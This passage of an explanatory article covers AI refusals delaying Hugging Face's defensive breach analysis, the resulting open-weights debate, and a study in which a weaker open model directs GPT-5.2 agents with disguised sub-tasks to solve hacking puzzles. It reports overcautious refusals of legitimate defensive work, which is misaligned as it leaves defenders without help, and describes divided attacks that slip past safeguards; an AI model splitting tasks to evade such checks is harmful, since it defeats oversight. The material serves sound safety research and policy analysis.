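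Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own computers. It reports completing in hours an analysis that would usually take days, so the refusals probably delayed it less than they would have delayed a company with no such model ready. Running the model privately also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving its systems. The company now recommends that defenders choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

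A safeguard that judges only the text of a request will tend to miss a divided attack, in which a harmless-looking request serves a harmful purpose, and to block a request like the one here, which looked harmful but had a defensive purpose. Making the safeguard stricter would reduce the first error only by increasing the second. Checking identities might help with both. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* reports that Hugging Face later joined OpenAI's Trusted Access programme.

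Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across leading models, which one incident could not show. Advance approval also does little for a small company that doesn't realize it needs access until it is under attack.

The incident soon became part of an argument about open-weight models. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council of science advisers, said the safeguards had impaired defence. Nvidia used the case to argue that defenders need open models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that open models may help attackers more than defenders in some areas, and that testing before release should settle the question. Nvidia, Anthropic and Hugging Face all have a commercial interest in the answer, and Hugging Face's business depends on sharing open models. Hugging Face nevertheless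 drew a more modest conclusion than some others did, writing that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

### Testing a model together with weaker ones

If a provider can't reliably spot a divided task in its traffic, it could still measure before release how much its model would contribute to one. OpenAI's published ratings for two recent models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber, don't measure this. According to The Next Web, OpenAI rated both models High for hacking, below the top level, Critical, under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to classify dangerous capabilities. The ratings cover each model individually, so a model could keep the same rating whether it helped an open-weight agent a lot or not at all. They also don't show whether OpenAI separately tests what such an agent can do with a model's help.

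Rating a model individually gives a rough upper limit on the capability that a weaker partner could draw on. It doesn't measure how much of that capability an attacker can reach through the public version, which developers need to know when deciding how far to rely on refusals.

Brown and colleagues have already shown that such a test is practical. Before studying detection, they measured how well their distributed attack worked on ten difficult hacking puzzles from CyBench. Working alone, gpt-oss-120b solved none. It solved 37% when it directed GPT-5.2 agents with disguised instructions and 40% with undisguised ones. Since the disguise made no clear difference, GPT-5.2 was apparently willing to do this work anyway, so the experiment provides little evidence about getting around refusals. Some of the gain may also have come from the software that coordinated the agents, which gpt-oss-120b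 didn't have when it worked alone.

The choice of partner matters even more. Brown and colleagues replaced gpt-oss-120b with GLM-5, a stronger open-weight model that solved 90% of the puzzles alone. When GLM-5 directed GPT-5.2 agents, it solved 90% with disguised instructions and 100% without the disguise. A developer that tested GPT-5.2 only with gpt-oss-120b would have found a large gain, while one that used GLM-5 would have found almost none.
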